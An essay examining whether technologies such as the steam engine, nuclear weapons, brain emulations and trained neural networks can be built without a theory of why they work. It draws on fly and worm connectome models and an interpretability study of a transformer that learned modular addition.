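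Selective breeding is the closest of the five cases to training a neural network, because a breeder judges results and never specifies the genes. Farmers in Mexico began turning a wild grass into maize about 9,000 years ago by replanting seed from the plants they preferred. They needed to know only that offspring tend to resemble their parents. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and most biologists overlooked them until 1900.

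These inventions refute the premise that a technology must be understood before it can be built, if "understand" means having a theory of why it works. But each builder knew something useful about the materials or the procedure, so the inventions do not show that ignorance is harmless.

### When trial and error was not enough

With nuclear weapons, the theory came first. Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of a reaction that could sustain one. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch had explained what had happened. In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb might need only a kilogram or so of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. Their figure was much too low, but it helped persuade the British government that a bomb was feasible. Five years later, the United States dropped a uranium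 bomb on Hiroshima without a full test of the design, because its physicists were confident that it would work.

Tinkering would hardly have produced an atomic bomb, because a chain reaction has a threshold. If each split atom causes two more to split, after 80 rounds about 2⁸⁰, or 10²⁴, atoms are splitting, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. If each causes only 0.9 on average, the reaction dies out. An experimenter with too little uranium-235 gets no small explosion to improve on, and producing enough of it required factories that no government would have paid for without calculations showing that a bomb could work. But even the bomb's physicists lacked a full theory of the forces inside the nucleus, so they measured how readily neutrons split uranium and used the measurements in their equations.

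The alchemists had neither the theory nor a process that could work. For centuries they tried to make gold from cheaper metals by heating, dissolving and mixing them. Chemical reactions rearrange the outer electrons of atoms, but gold differs from lead in the number of protons in the nucleus. Changing a nucleus typically involves around a million times as much energy per atom as a chemical reaction, so nothing the alchemists did in a furnace could have succeeded. In 1941, physicists made a little radioactive gold from mercury, using neutrons.

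| Case | What the builders had | First success | Main theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Experiments on air pressure | 1712 | 1824 to about 1850 |
| Aeroplane | Gliders and wind-tunnel measurements | 1903 | 1902 to 1918 |
| Smallpox vaccine | Deliberate infection; reports about milkmaids | 1796 | Late 19th century onwards |
| Aspirin | Willow bark; the molecule's structure | 1897 | 1971 |
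| Maize | Resemblance between parents and offspring | About 9,000 years ago | 1866, accepted from 1900 |
| Nuclear bomb | Theory of chain reactions; measurements of uranium | 1945 | 1933 to 1940 |
| Gold from other metals | Reliable tests for gold | 1941, by physicists | 1911 to 1919 |

### What the successful builders had

The alchemists could tell real gold from fake, but they couldn't tell whether one failed recipe was closer to success than another. A yellower metal was no closer to being gold. The Cornish engineers could measure a small saving in coal and keep the change that produced it. Without such a measure, people can persist with useless methods. Doctors bled their patients for some two thousand years, partly because many patients recover whatever the doctor does.

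The successful builders also started with something that already worked a little, whereas no alchemist had a process that made even a tiny amount of gold. Other people had flown gliders before the Wrights, and willow bark relieved fevers before chemists set out to improve on it. An inventor who starts this way needs only to find a slightly better version, then another.

Measurements can partly substitute for a theory. The Wrights could use their tables to predict the lift of a given wing at a given angle, but not to explain it. AI developers use scaling laws, which are measured relations between a network's size and its performance, in much the same way.

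In a laboratory experiment, researchers in Lille tested whether people can improve a device without coming to understand it better. They gave students a wheel with a sliding weight on each of its four spokes and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Each student made five attempts, then passed the last two settings and their scores to the next student in a chain of five. Across 14 chains, the average speed rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first students to 146 for the last, with a maximum possible speed of about 154. Scores on a test of how the wheel worked did not rise. In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory. Their wheels improved no faster, and students who inherited a theory about only one of the two relevant factors tended to learn less about the other.

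In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, a researcher named Morin objects that imperfect understanding is not the same as none. The students did not move the weights at random, and they avoided settings that would have made the wheel worse in every way. This point is fair, and it also applies to AI developers, who have plenty of hunches about what will help. But a hunch about which change to try next is much less than the understanding required under the strong version of the objection to Kurzweil's and Yudkowsky's forecasts.

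History gives more support to the practical version. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian, shared the 2025 economics prize for work on why growth became continuous after the industrial revolution. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025), he showed that for inventions to keep leading to further inventions, people need to know why things work, not only that they work. Before the industrial revolution, people often lacked such explanations and found it hard to build on existing inventions. The economics website Econlib cites the spinning jenny as an invention a tinkerer made without scientific principles, and notes that such know-how can run into dead ends.

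Maize followed this pattern. American yields stayed at around 26 bushels an acre from the 1860s to the 1930s. Farmers then adopted hybrids that breeders had developed with the help of genetics, and yields have since risen to more than 170 bushels, though fertiliser and machinery account for part of the increase. AI could stall in the same way if trial and error stops producing improvements. But Mokyr was explaining growth that lasts for centuries, and developers might reach human-level AI before that happens.

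Aspirin also illustrates the control version, because people can understand why something works and still know little about how it can go wrong. People had been taking aspirin for about eighty years before doctors linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from viral infections. By then Vane had explained how the drug relieves pain, but his explanation did not reveal this danger. Doctors found it by comparing children who had fallen ill with children who had not.

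### Yudkowsky's challenge

In 2008, Yudkowsky asked for an example of a system that people had copied part by part without understanding its higher levels. He also asked for a second example, and whether either was important. In *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a later discussion of one of his essays, a reader points out that machine learning routinely produces working programs that people don't understand. That is a good reply to the claim that builders need understanding, but it is not the kind of example Yudkowsky asked for, because a trained network is not a copy of anything.

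Soviet engineers copied an American B-29 bomber that had landed in their territory during the Second World War. They took it apart, reproduced it piece by piece, and flew the copy in 1947. But they had already designed their own bombers, so they understood the higher levels of the design well.

Biology has better candidates. In 2005, three years before Yudkowsky asked, American scientists recreated the influenza virus that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918. Researchers had worked out its genetic sequence from preserved tissue. The team put copies of the genes into living cells, which produced working virus that was lethal to mice. The scientists had reproduced the virus's deadliness before anyone understood it, and one reason for the work was to find out what caused it.

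In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute assembled the whole genome of a bacterium, about a million chemical letters long. They put it into a cell of a related species, which then lived and divided using the synthetic genome. The team later tried to reduce the genome to only the genes a cell needs to live. Their first design, based largely on what molecular biologists knew, did not produce a living cell. They succeeded in 2016 after several rounds of building and testing, but they still did not know what 149 of the remaining 473 genes did.

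These two cases meet the challenge as Yudkowsky worded it, so he was wrong if he thought no example existed. They are weaker precedents for copying a brain, because the scientists copied the genes but relied on machinery in existing cells for the hardest part, reading them. A computer running a scanned brain would have no such machinery, as Allen and Greaves pointed out. Nobody has yet copied a complicated system in this way without an existing system that could already run the copy.

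### Rahimi and LeCun on alchemy

AI researchers themselves have argued about these precedents. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, compared machine learning to alchemy while accepting an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He said that alchemy was fine for photo-sharing services, but that people were now building systems that affected health care and public debate, and he wanted those to rest on reliable knowledge. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a philosophical work, quotes this passage and takes his side.

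Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that engineering had "almost always preceded the theoretical understanding", and gave the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer as examples. This happens, he said, because theorists prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance. He also warned that demanding theory first could do harm. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, he said, because nobody could prove that training them would reach a good solution, although in practice it often did.

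The steam engine fits LeCun's claim, and the aeroplane mostly does, but radio and the computer are weaker examples. Radio came before information theory, as he said, but after James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which had predicted radio waves in the 1860s. Turing described a general-purpose computer mathematically in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) takes nearly the opposite view from LeCun's, that *reliable* technology typically comes out of theoretical understanding. Both could be right, since the first working version of a device is often unreliable. Newcomen's engine worked, but engineers needed much more knowledge to make steam power efficient and safe.

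Rahimi disagreed with LeCun less than the word "alchemy" suggested. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he agreed that alchemical methods speed up work and solve immediate problems. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems so that newcomers could learn what experienced builders knew. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Recht wrote that by rigour they mainly meant better experiments, and that they were not asking anyone to slow down. They also corrected an example from the speech, in which a small change in how a computer rounded numbers had ruined a training run. This had looked like evidence that the method was fragile for reasons nobody understood. A colleague found that the change had rounded a setting of 0.999 up to 1, which made the program divide by zero. Finding this ordinary software bug required careful checking but no theory of learning.

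Neither man was defending the strong version. Rahimi's concern was closer to the control version, which a comparison with cryptography helps explain. In *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a teacher of cryptography says the field resembled alchemy before Claude Shannon's mathematical work in the 1940s and the invention of public-key methods in the 1970s. Anyone can check that a cipher scrambles and unscrambles a message, but its designer's failure to break it is weak evidence that a cleverer enemy couldn't. The Vigenère cipher was reputed to be unbreakable for about three centuries, until Friedrich Kasiski published a general way to break it in 1863. AI developers likewise have better tests of what a system can do than of whether it will behave safely.

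Since 2017, practice has stayed well ahead of theory. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) still calls the training and use of large models "more alchemy than science". Developers found most of their methods by trial and error, and shared benchmarks let them compare results. In Nguyen's account, testing now substitutes for understanding. Some older theory would have misled developers by suggesting that very large networks would do worse on new examples, when in practice larger ones often do better.

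But Simon and colleagues also argue that a theory is beginning to emerge, much as thermodynamics followed the steam engine, and parts of it are already useful. One part concerns the step size in gradient descent. With the usual set-up, the best step size changes as a network gets wider (that is, as each layer gets more units), and searching for it on a very large network is expensive. Mathematical work on infinitely wide networks produced rules of the form:

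step size = base value × widthᶜ

If c is −1, for example, a network ten times as wide needs a step a tenth as large. When developers choose these exponents correctly, the best base value stays nearly the same at every width, so they can find it on a small, cheap network and reuse it on a large one. The theory does not fully explain why this works so well at the sizes people use, and it does not explain what intelligence is. It describes the training procedure, and developers had already built capable systems without it.

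### The limits of analogy

A list of inventions that came before their theories cannot show how often builders succeed without a theory, so LeCun's examples don't support his "almost always." People remember the steam engine and forget most of the machines that never worked. Five successes would be a 50 percent success rate if inventors without a theory made ten serious attempts at important technologies, but only 1 percent if they made 500. Nobody has a full list of the attempts. The critics' examples have the same weakness, because anyone who wants to show that theory is essential can choose the nuclear bomb.

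The cases are also a poor guide to dates. Hoffmann made aspirin about 134 years after Stone reported on willow bark, whereas the Wrights went from a disappointing glider to powered flight in just over two years. Builders might be able to increase intelligence a little at a time and measure their progress, as they can with lift. Or some essential part of intelligence might be like a chain reaction, with no sign of success below a threshold.

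## Neuroscience experiments: does copying a brain's wiring reproduce its function?

Whole brain emulation would copy a mind by scanning a brain and running the scan as a program. In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote that this would not require understanding the brain as a whole. Engineers would need a record of its parts and connections, and the rules by which each part changes from one moment to the next. They argued that a computer that applied those rules repeatedly would behave as the brain does.

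If they are right, the strong version of the objection does not apply to emulation, and the remaining question is whether engineers can obtain the record and the rules.

### What a copy has to include

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, but an emulation has to produce them by the same internal steps. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the event or report that it had no such memory.

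To build an emulation, researchers would have to measure at least five things:

- Wiring, meaning which neurons connect to which. Researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The finished map is a connectome.
- Synapse strengths, meaning how much a signal from one neuron changes the next. Researchers can count the synapses in the images, but can only estimate their strength.
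- Cell types. Neurons differ in the molecules that determine how readily they fire, and electron microscope images reveal little about these.
- Chemical signalling. Neurons also release substances such as neuropeptides, which can spread beyond the synapse and change how whole circuits behave.
- Change over time. Synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish as an animal learns, but a map of dead tissue records a single moment.

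Zanichelli and colleagues say only experiments can settle how much of this detail a faithful copy needs and whether it must also include individual molecules and the brain's other cells.

Recordings from living animals would help, because a modeller can adjust unknown values until the model's activity matches the recordings. But no one has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once while telling individual neurons apart. The closest attempts cover about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of a roundworm's neurons.

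### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether neuroscientists' usual methods would explain how a system works if they had every measurement they wanted. They chose the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. It was the processor in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect and written a simulation accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three of the games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours.

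In one experiment they disabled each transistor in turn, as neuroscientists study what an animal can no longer do after losing part of its brain. They did this by forcing the transistor to stay on, then checked whether each of three games still ran far enough to draw its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for only one. Disabling any of the rest made no difference.

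A transistor can be necessary for only one game because it performs a simple operation, such as adding two digits, that the other games can do without. A neuroscientist who found that a transistor was necessary only for Donkey Kong might wrongly conclude that it was specialised for that game.

The other methods also gave some true and some misleading results. Jonas and Kording found a few transistors whose activity was strongly related to the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, though none of these directly controls brightness. A statistical test for which regions influence which correctly found that the registers, small stores for numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. A method for finding patterns across all the transistors detected the chip's clock and the signal for reading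 or writing memory. None of the methods revealed the basic cycle in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too readily from chips to brains. Neurons are noisy, vary far more than transistors and have many more inputs, and the brain evolved, whereas engineers designed the chip. Some of these differences should make the chip easier to study. But the brain's regions may be more specialised than the chip's, which would make experiments that remove a part more informative in brains.

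The experiments were also limited, because the chip ran only the start-up of each game and the two researchers did not write simple programs to isolate one operation at a time. Neuroscientists try to design tasks that isolate operations in this way. The researchers admit that better theories would have helped, since someone who knows that a processor contains adders can look for one. Their results are therefore good evidence that more data won't automatically produce understanding, but not that the brain is beyond understanding.

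The simulation did run the games, using the wiring and a rule for how a transistor behaves, and someone who knew nothing about instructions or registers could have run it. This counts against Kurzweil's plan, which depends on extracting principles from brain data, but is more encouraging for emulation, which would copy the brain without extracting any.

But the chip has one type of transistor, and engineers already knew how it behaved. Even so, the photographs did not show one of the chip's layers, and the team had to infer another 1,018 transistors from the layout of the circuit. Anyone copying a brain will have to infer much more while knowing much less about how its parts behave.

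### Forty years with a worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. In 1986, after some 15 years of work, John White and his colleagues published its wiring diagram, which they pieced together from several worms and which shows about 5,000 chemical synapses. If a wiring diagram were enough to reproduce what the worm's nervous system does, somebody could have emulated the worm decades ago.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has built a simulated worm that can crawl. But in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass only from the nervous system to the body, so the worm cannot respond to its surroundings. BAAIWorm, which a different team introduced in 2024, has signals in both directions. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in detail, and its simulated worm zigzags realistically towards an attractive chemical. The team checked five model neurons against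 electrical recordings from real ones, set the others by grouping neurons with similar functions, and used a program to search for synapse strengths that reproduced recorded brain activity.

Real worms also learn to avoid smells they associate with harm, search for food in an organised way and sleep. No simulation reproduces this range of behaviour.

The worm's wiring diagram shows where neurons connect but not whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron. Some signals also travel outside these connections. In 2023 Francesco Randi and his colleagues used light to activate neurons one at a time and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that reach other neurons without a synapse. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, which simulations leave out.

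Another group ignored the wiring and trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Their error fell by a factor of about 1.57 each time the data doubled. At that rate, predicting about two minutes ahead would take roughly 30 times as much data, or recordings from some 8,400 worms. Such a network would still be a simulation without a body or senses.

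The worm is strong evidence that wiring alone is not enough to reproduce a brain's function. It is weaker evidence against Sandberg and Bostrom's claim, because they said engineers would also need rules for how the parts behave, and biologists have measured only a small share of those rules. The effort has also been small; Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

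### The Blue Brain and Human Brain Projects

The largest efforts started with mammals. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, launched the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to build a detailed digital copy of a rodent's brain and eventually a human one. In 2009 he said people could build a model of the human brain within ten years.

In 2015 the project published a model of about 31,000 neurons in roughly a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. Nobody had mapped the wiring of that tissue, so the team inferred about 37 million synapses from the shapes of neurons and a limited set of measurements. The model reproduced some patterns of activity seen in real tissue, but it wasn't connected to a body and performed no task. The project ended in 2024 without producing a working copy of a whole rodent brain.

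Markram also led the Human Brain Project, whose best-known aim was to simulate the human brain. The European Union launched it in 2013 with a planned budget of about a billion euros over ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow approach and its management, and the project soon had new leaders and broader goals. By the time it closed in 2023, it had spent about 600 million euros. It produced detailed brain atlases and shared computing services for researchers, but it did not simulate a human brain.

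A reviewer of *The digital sphinx*, a 2026 paper on brain models, cites the "failed Blue Brain mega-project" as a lesson that adding biological detail does not necessarily bring insight. Both projects did fail to meet their original aims, and Markram's ten-year forecast supports the practical version of the objection. But neither project had a complete connectome of the brain it was meant to copy, so they did not test what researchers could do with one.

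### The fruit fly

That test became possible in 2024, when a consortium called FlyWire published the complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. Mineault (2026) writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that correcting the first version by hand took 33 person-years.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this map into a working model of 127,400 neurons. Each neuron has a voltage that drifts back to a resting level when nothing happens. When a neuron fires, it changes the voltage of every neuron it connects to:

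change in voltage = sign × number of synapses × W

The sign is positive if the firing neuron excites others and negative if it inhibits them. Software predicted which of the two each neuron does from the microscope images. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. W, the effect of a single synapse, is the same throughout the brain and was the only value the team had to tune. If W were 0.25 millivolts and the threshold were 7 millivolts above rest, a neuron with 30 synapses onto another could make it fire with one signal, while a neuron with 10 synapses would need at least three signals in quick succession.

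This model leaves out almost everything on the list of measurements except wiring. Its neurons all behave alike, it doesn't learn, and it has no neuropeptides. Yet when the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the signals reached a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. To check that the wiring was responsible, they randomly shuffled the connection strengths. The motor neuron responded in every run with the real wiring but in only one of 100 shuffled versions.

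They also used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis when activated, then tested each type in live flies using light:

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. That slightly overstates its skill, because predicting "no extension" every time would have been right about 92. Its positive predictions are a better measure. Of 11, 10 were correct, while picking 11 types at random would have found only one or two of the 14 that work. The model missed four of those 14.

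Some of the model's mistakes came from what the team had left out. Neurons in the model stay silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model therefore failed on a cell type called Phantom, which may work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also failed on a type called Usnea, which appears to signal with neuropeptides, which the model does not include. When the team blocked a gene that Usnea cells need to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if the cells had been silenced.

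The model needed no theory of how a fly decides to eat. But the team had to know which neurons detect sugar and which one moves the proboscis, and biologists had spent years finding out. Without that knowledge the program would still have run, but nobody could have simulated the taste of sugar or recognized the signal to move the proboscis.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, filled the gaps differently. They modelled 64 types of cell in the part of the fly's brain that detects movement, covering tens of thousands of neurons. They fixed the wiring to match the connectome, then trained the network to detect motion, using gradient descent to find the unknown properties of its neurons and synapses. Although they did not train it on recordings of brain activity, its neurons responded much as real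 ones had in 26 earlier studies.

This is an impressive result, but to get it the team had to know what the circuit was for as well as what its parts were. Motion detection is a well-understood task, and a modeller can easily state what counts as success. It would be much harder to say what a small region of human cortex is for.

A connectome can also help people understand a circuit. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used the wiring of the fly's visual system to predict that six cell types respond to the local orientation of what the fly sees and help it recognise shapes. This is more hopeful than the microprocessor study. But Seung knew what kind of circuit to look for from decades of research into how other animals detect orientation. Other researchers still have to test his predictions.

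Newer maps add the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Rachel Wilson, a neurobiologist at Harvard, told The Transmitter that earlier connectomes were like "a brain in a vat". Modellers can use the newer maps to trace signals from the brain towards the muscles, where they previously had to stop or guess. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) puts the fly's synaptic connections at about 100 million, compared with at most tens of thousands in the worms and sea squirts that had complete maps before. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord has over 166,000 neurons.

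### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, the head of the company Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and eating, with the words "We've uploaded a fruit fly". He claimed 91 percent behavioural accuracy, according to Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d’une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026), and said he thought the fly was conscious in a limited way. Another announcement, reprinted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, credited the behaviours to the emulated brain's own circuits and said the underlying model predicted motor behaviour with 95 percent accuracy. That figure matches the 101 correct predictions out of 106 in the proboscis experiment, which was a much narrower test.

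The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is far more modest. The team connected Shiu and colleagues' brain model and the vision model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. A real fly has more than a thousand descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. Eon used a handful of them to control turning, speed, grooming and feeding. Separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The team set by hand how strongly each neuron affected the body. They described the activity in the visual system as "somewhat 'decorative'" because it had little influence on what the fly did.

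A few weeks later Bing Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues connected a roundworm's connectome to a simulated fly's body for the paper *The digital sphinx*. They trained an artificial network to translate between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs, and the fly walked. A worm has no legs, so its wiring can't contain instructions for walking, and the trained network must have supplied most of the skill. A simulated fly's ability to walk is therefore poor evidence that its builders have copied a fly's brain.

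The paper's reviewers agreed with this warning but thought the experiment needed more controls. The paper suggested that a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's, but did not test one. Worms crawl by rhythmic bending, so the translator might have been using a real rhythm from the worm's circuits. Even so, Eon has to show that its fly behaves better with the correct wiring than with scrambled wiring. Shiu and colleagues did this for the proboscis in 2024, but the video came with no such comparison.

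Philip Shiu, who now leads engineering at Eon, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, also rejected the claim in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*.

More demonstrations followed in September 2026, when hobbyists used the new male connectome to play video games. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could examine did not show a complete path from the senses to movement. In one, a fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber. Its creator said that it had learned a single track and made little use of what the fly could see. Mineault's verdict on all of the demonstrations was that "we have not uploaded flies".

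### From a cubic millimetre to a human brain

The largest detailed map of mammalian brain tissue covers one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the mouse's brain. The map, which the MICrONS consortium published in 2025, contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, roughly ten times as many synapses as FlyWire found in a whole fly's brain. People have corrected the software's tracing for only a small fraction of the neurons. Before mapping the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched films, so this is one of the few data sets with both wiring and activity from the same animal.

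A human brain fills more than a million cubic millimetres. The largest sample of human brain tissue mapped so far is about one cubic millimetre, and researchers have fully corrected the reconstructions of 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a whole human brain would take up at least 2 zettabytes, or 2 billion terabytes, though the best compression could reduce that more than a hundredfold.

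The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm wiring map to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

The largest complete wiring map grew from 302 neurons in 1986 to about 140,000 in 2024, doubling about every 4.3 years. Mapping a human brain would take another 19 doublings, or more than 80 years at that rate. Two maps are a poor basis for a trend, and better machines could shorten this time considerably. But mapping would have to become much faster to produce a human connectome by 2045, let alone 2029.

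Recording neurons' activity is even harder than mapping their wiring. Researchers can take their time slicing a dead brain to map it, but they have to record activity in a living animal without damaging it. The current record is about a million neurons in a mouse, around 1 percent of its brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They propose measuring everything in worms, zebrafish and flies first, to learn which details matter and how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules. Modellers could then apply those rules to a mammal's connectome.

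The complexity brake seems to describe this part of neuroscience better than it describes mapping. Computing power is not the main obstacle, since researchers have already run simulations approaching the scale of a human brain, though these used simplified neurons and were not based on a map of any person's wiring.

Researchers have partly copied a fly's brain without needing a theory of thought. But every working model has depended on knowledge of how neurons behave, and modellers have filled the gaps by guessing, by adjusting values to match recordings or by training. The more they rely on training, the less the result depends on the original brain. Someone with a human connectome but few other measurements could train the missing values until the model talked like a person. The model might be intelligent, but like the language model trained on a diary, it could make up the memories the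 scan missed.

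## Laboratory experiments: networks that learned to add and were explained afterwards

Researchers who study a trained network can read all of its weights, record every unit while it works, change any of them, and run it again under exactly the same conditions. Neuroscientists can't do this with a brain. But the researchers usually don't know what method the weights carry out. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats the study of trained networks as something like a natural science.

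Arithmetic suits this research because anyone can check the answers and mathematicians already know many ways to reach them. Yudkowsky also used addition in his parable "Artificial Addition", which ridiculed the idea of training a network to add without understanding how it would do so. Several teams have since studied networks trained this way, then worked out at least part of what the networks had learned.

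### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

The first full case came from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a network on modular addition, which works like a clock. Five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, because the count starts again at 12. In their version the count starts again at 113, so 50 + 80 equals 17 (130 − 113).

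The network was a small transformer, the type behind today's language models. A transformer has attention layers, which copy information from one position in the input to another, and MLP layers, which process the information at each position. This one had a single layer of each kind and about 226,000 weights. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 51 comes after 50.

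There are 113 × 113, or 12,769, possible sums. The team trained the network on 30 percent of them, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the test sums, like a student who had memorised the answers. The team kept training it, and after about 10,000 passes through the same training sums, its accuracy on the test sums rose to nearly 100 percent. Other researchers had reported delayed jumps like this in 2022 and called them "grokking".

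The team had supplied sums, answers, a measure of error and a training procedure, but no method of adding. The network correctly answered some 8,900 sums it had not been trained on, which it could not have done from memory, so it must have learned a method. The team looked for that method in the weights.

### How rotations add

The network turns each number into a rotation. In the simplest version, a full circle has 113 steps of about 3.19 degrees each, so 50 is a turn of 159.3 degrees and 80 is a turn of 254.9 degrees. Together they make 414.2 degrees. Because a full circle ends where it began, the count starts again at 113, and the result is 54.2 degrees, or 17 steps.

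The network works with positions on the circle instead of the angles themselves. Its first weights convert each number into the cosine and sine of its angle:

- 50: cosine −0.935, sine 0.354
- 80: cosine −0.261, sine −0.965

Two identities from school trigonometry then give the position of the sum, where *a* and *b* stand for the angles of the two numbers:

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b* = 0.244 + 0.342 = 0.586

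sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b* = −0.092 + 0.903 = 0.811

These are the cosine and sine of 54.2 degrees. Finally, the network gives each of the 113 possible answers a score. If *c* is the angle of a possible answer:

score = cos(*a* + *b*) cos *c* + sin(*a* + *b*) sin *c*

This score equals the cosine of the gap between the two angles. For 17 there is no gap, so the score is 1, the highest possible. But 18 is only 3.19 degrees away and scores 0.998, which would make mistakes likely. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined avoided this by using five faster rotations at once, with steps 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large. The correct answer still scores 1 on each of them, while an answer that is one too high does much worse:

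| Size of step | Gap for an answer one too high | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 14 times | 44.6° | 0.71 |
| 35 times | 111.5° | −0.37 |
| 41 times | 130.6° | −0.65 |
| 42 times | 133.8° | −0.69 |
| 52 times | 165.7° | −0.97 |

If the five rotations count equally, 17 gets a total of 5 and 18 gets about −2.

This description could match the network's answers without describing how it computes them, so the team tested it on the network's parts. Of the 512 units in the MLP layer, 433 each mostly followed a single rotation. When the team replaced the activity of those units with simple trigonometric formulas, the error rose by only 3 percent and the accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five rotations from the output made the error much larger, while removing everything except the five rotations reduced the error by 70 percent.

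### The delayed jump

Knowing the method also let the team see what had happened before the jump. They deleted the five rotations from the network's output at earlier stages of training. From about the 1,400th pass, the deletion increasingly harmed its answers on the training sums, although its accuracy on new sums had not yet improved. The network was already acquiring the rotation method, but its memorised answers were still interfering with that method.

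The training included weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. The rotation method needs smaller weights than memorising thousands of answers does, so weight decay gradually removed the memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped during the last part of this process, between about the 9,400th and 14,000th passes. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks' accuracy on new sums never jumped.

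An ability that seems to appear at a threshold, like a chain reaction, may therefore have been growing unseen. This is a worry for anyone who uses test scores to predict what a network will soon be able to do. The finding doesn't yet help much with prediction, because Nanda and colleagues had to know the method the network ended up with before they could look for its beginnings, and they had no general way to tell when a jump in performance would come.

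### Other operations, other methods

Even this small case is not fully understood. Other researchers found that some transformers trained on the same task combine the rotations differently. They named this method the "Pizza" algorithm to distinguish it from the original "Clock". A year after the first study, *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) still called it challenging to fully understand how transformers do modular addition, particularly in theory.

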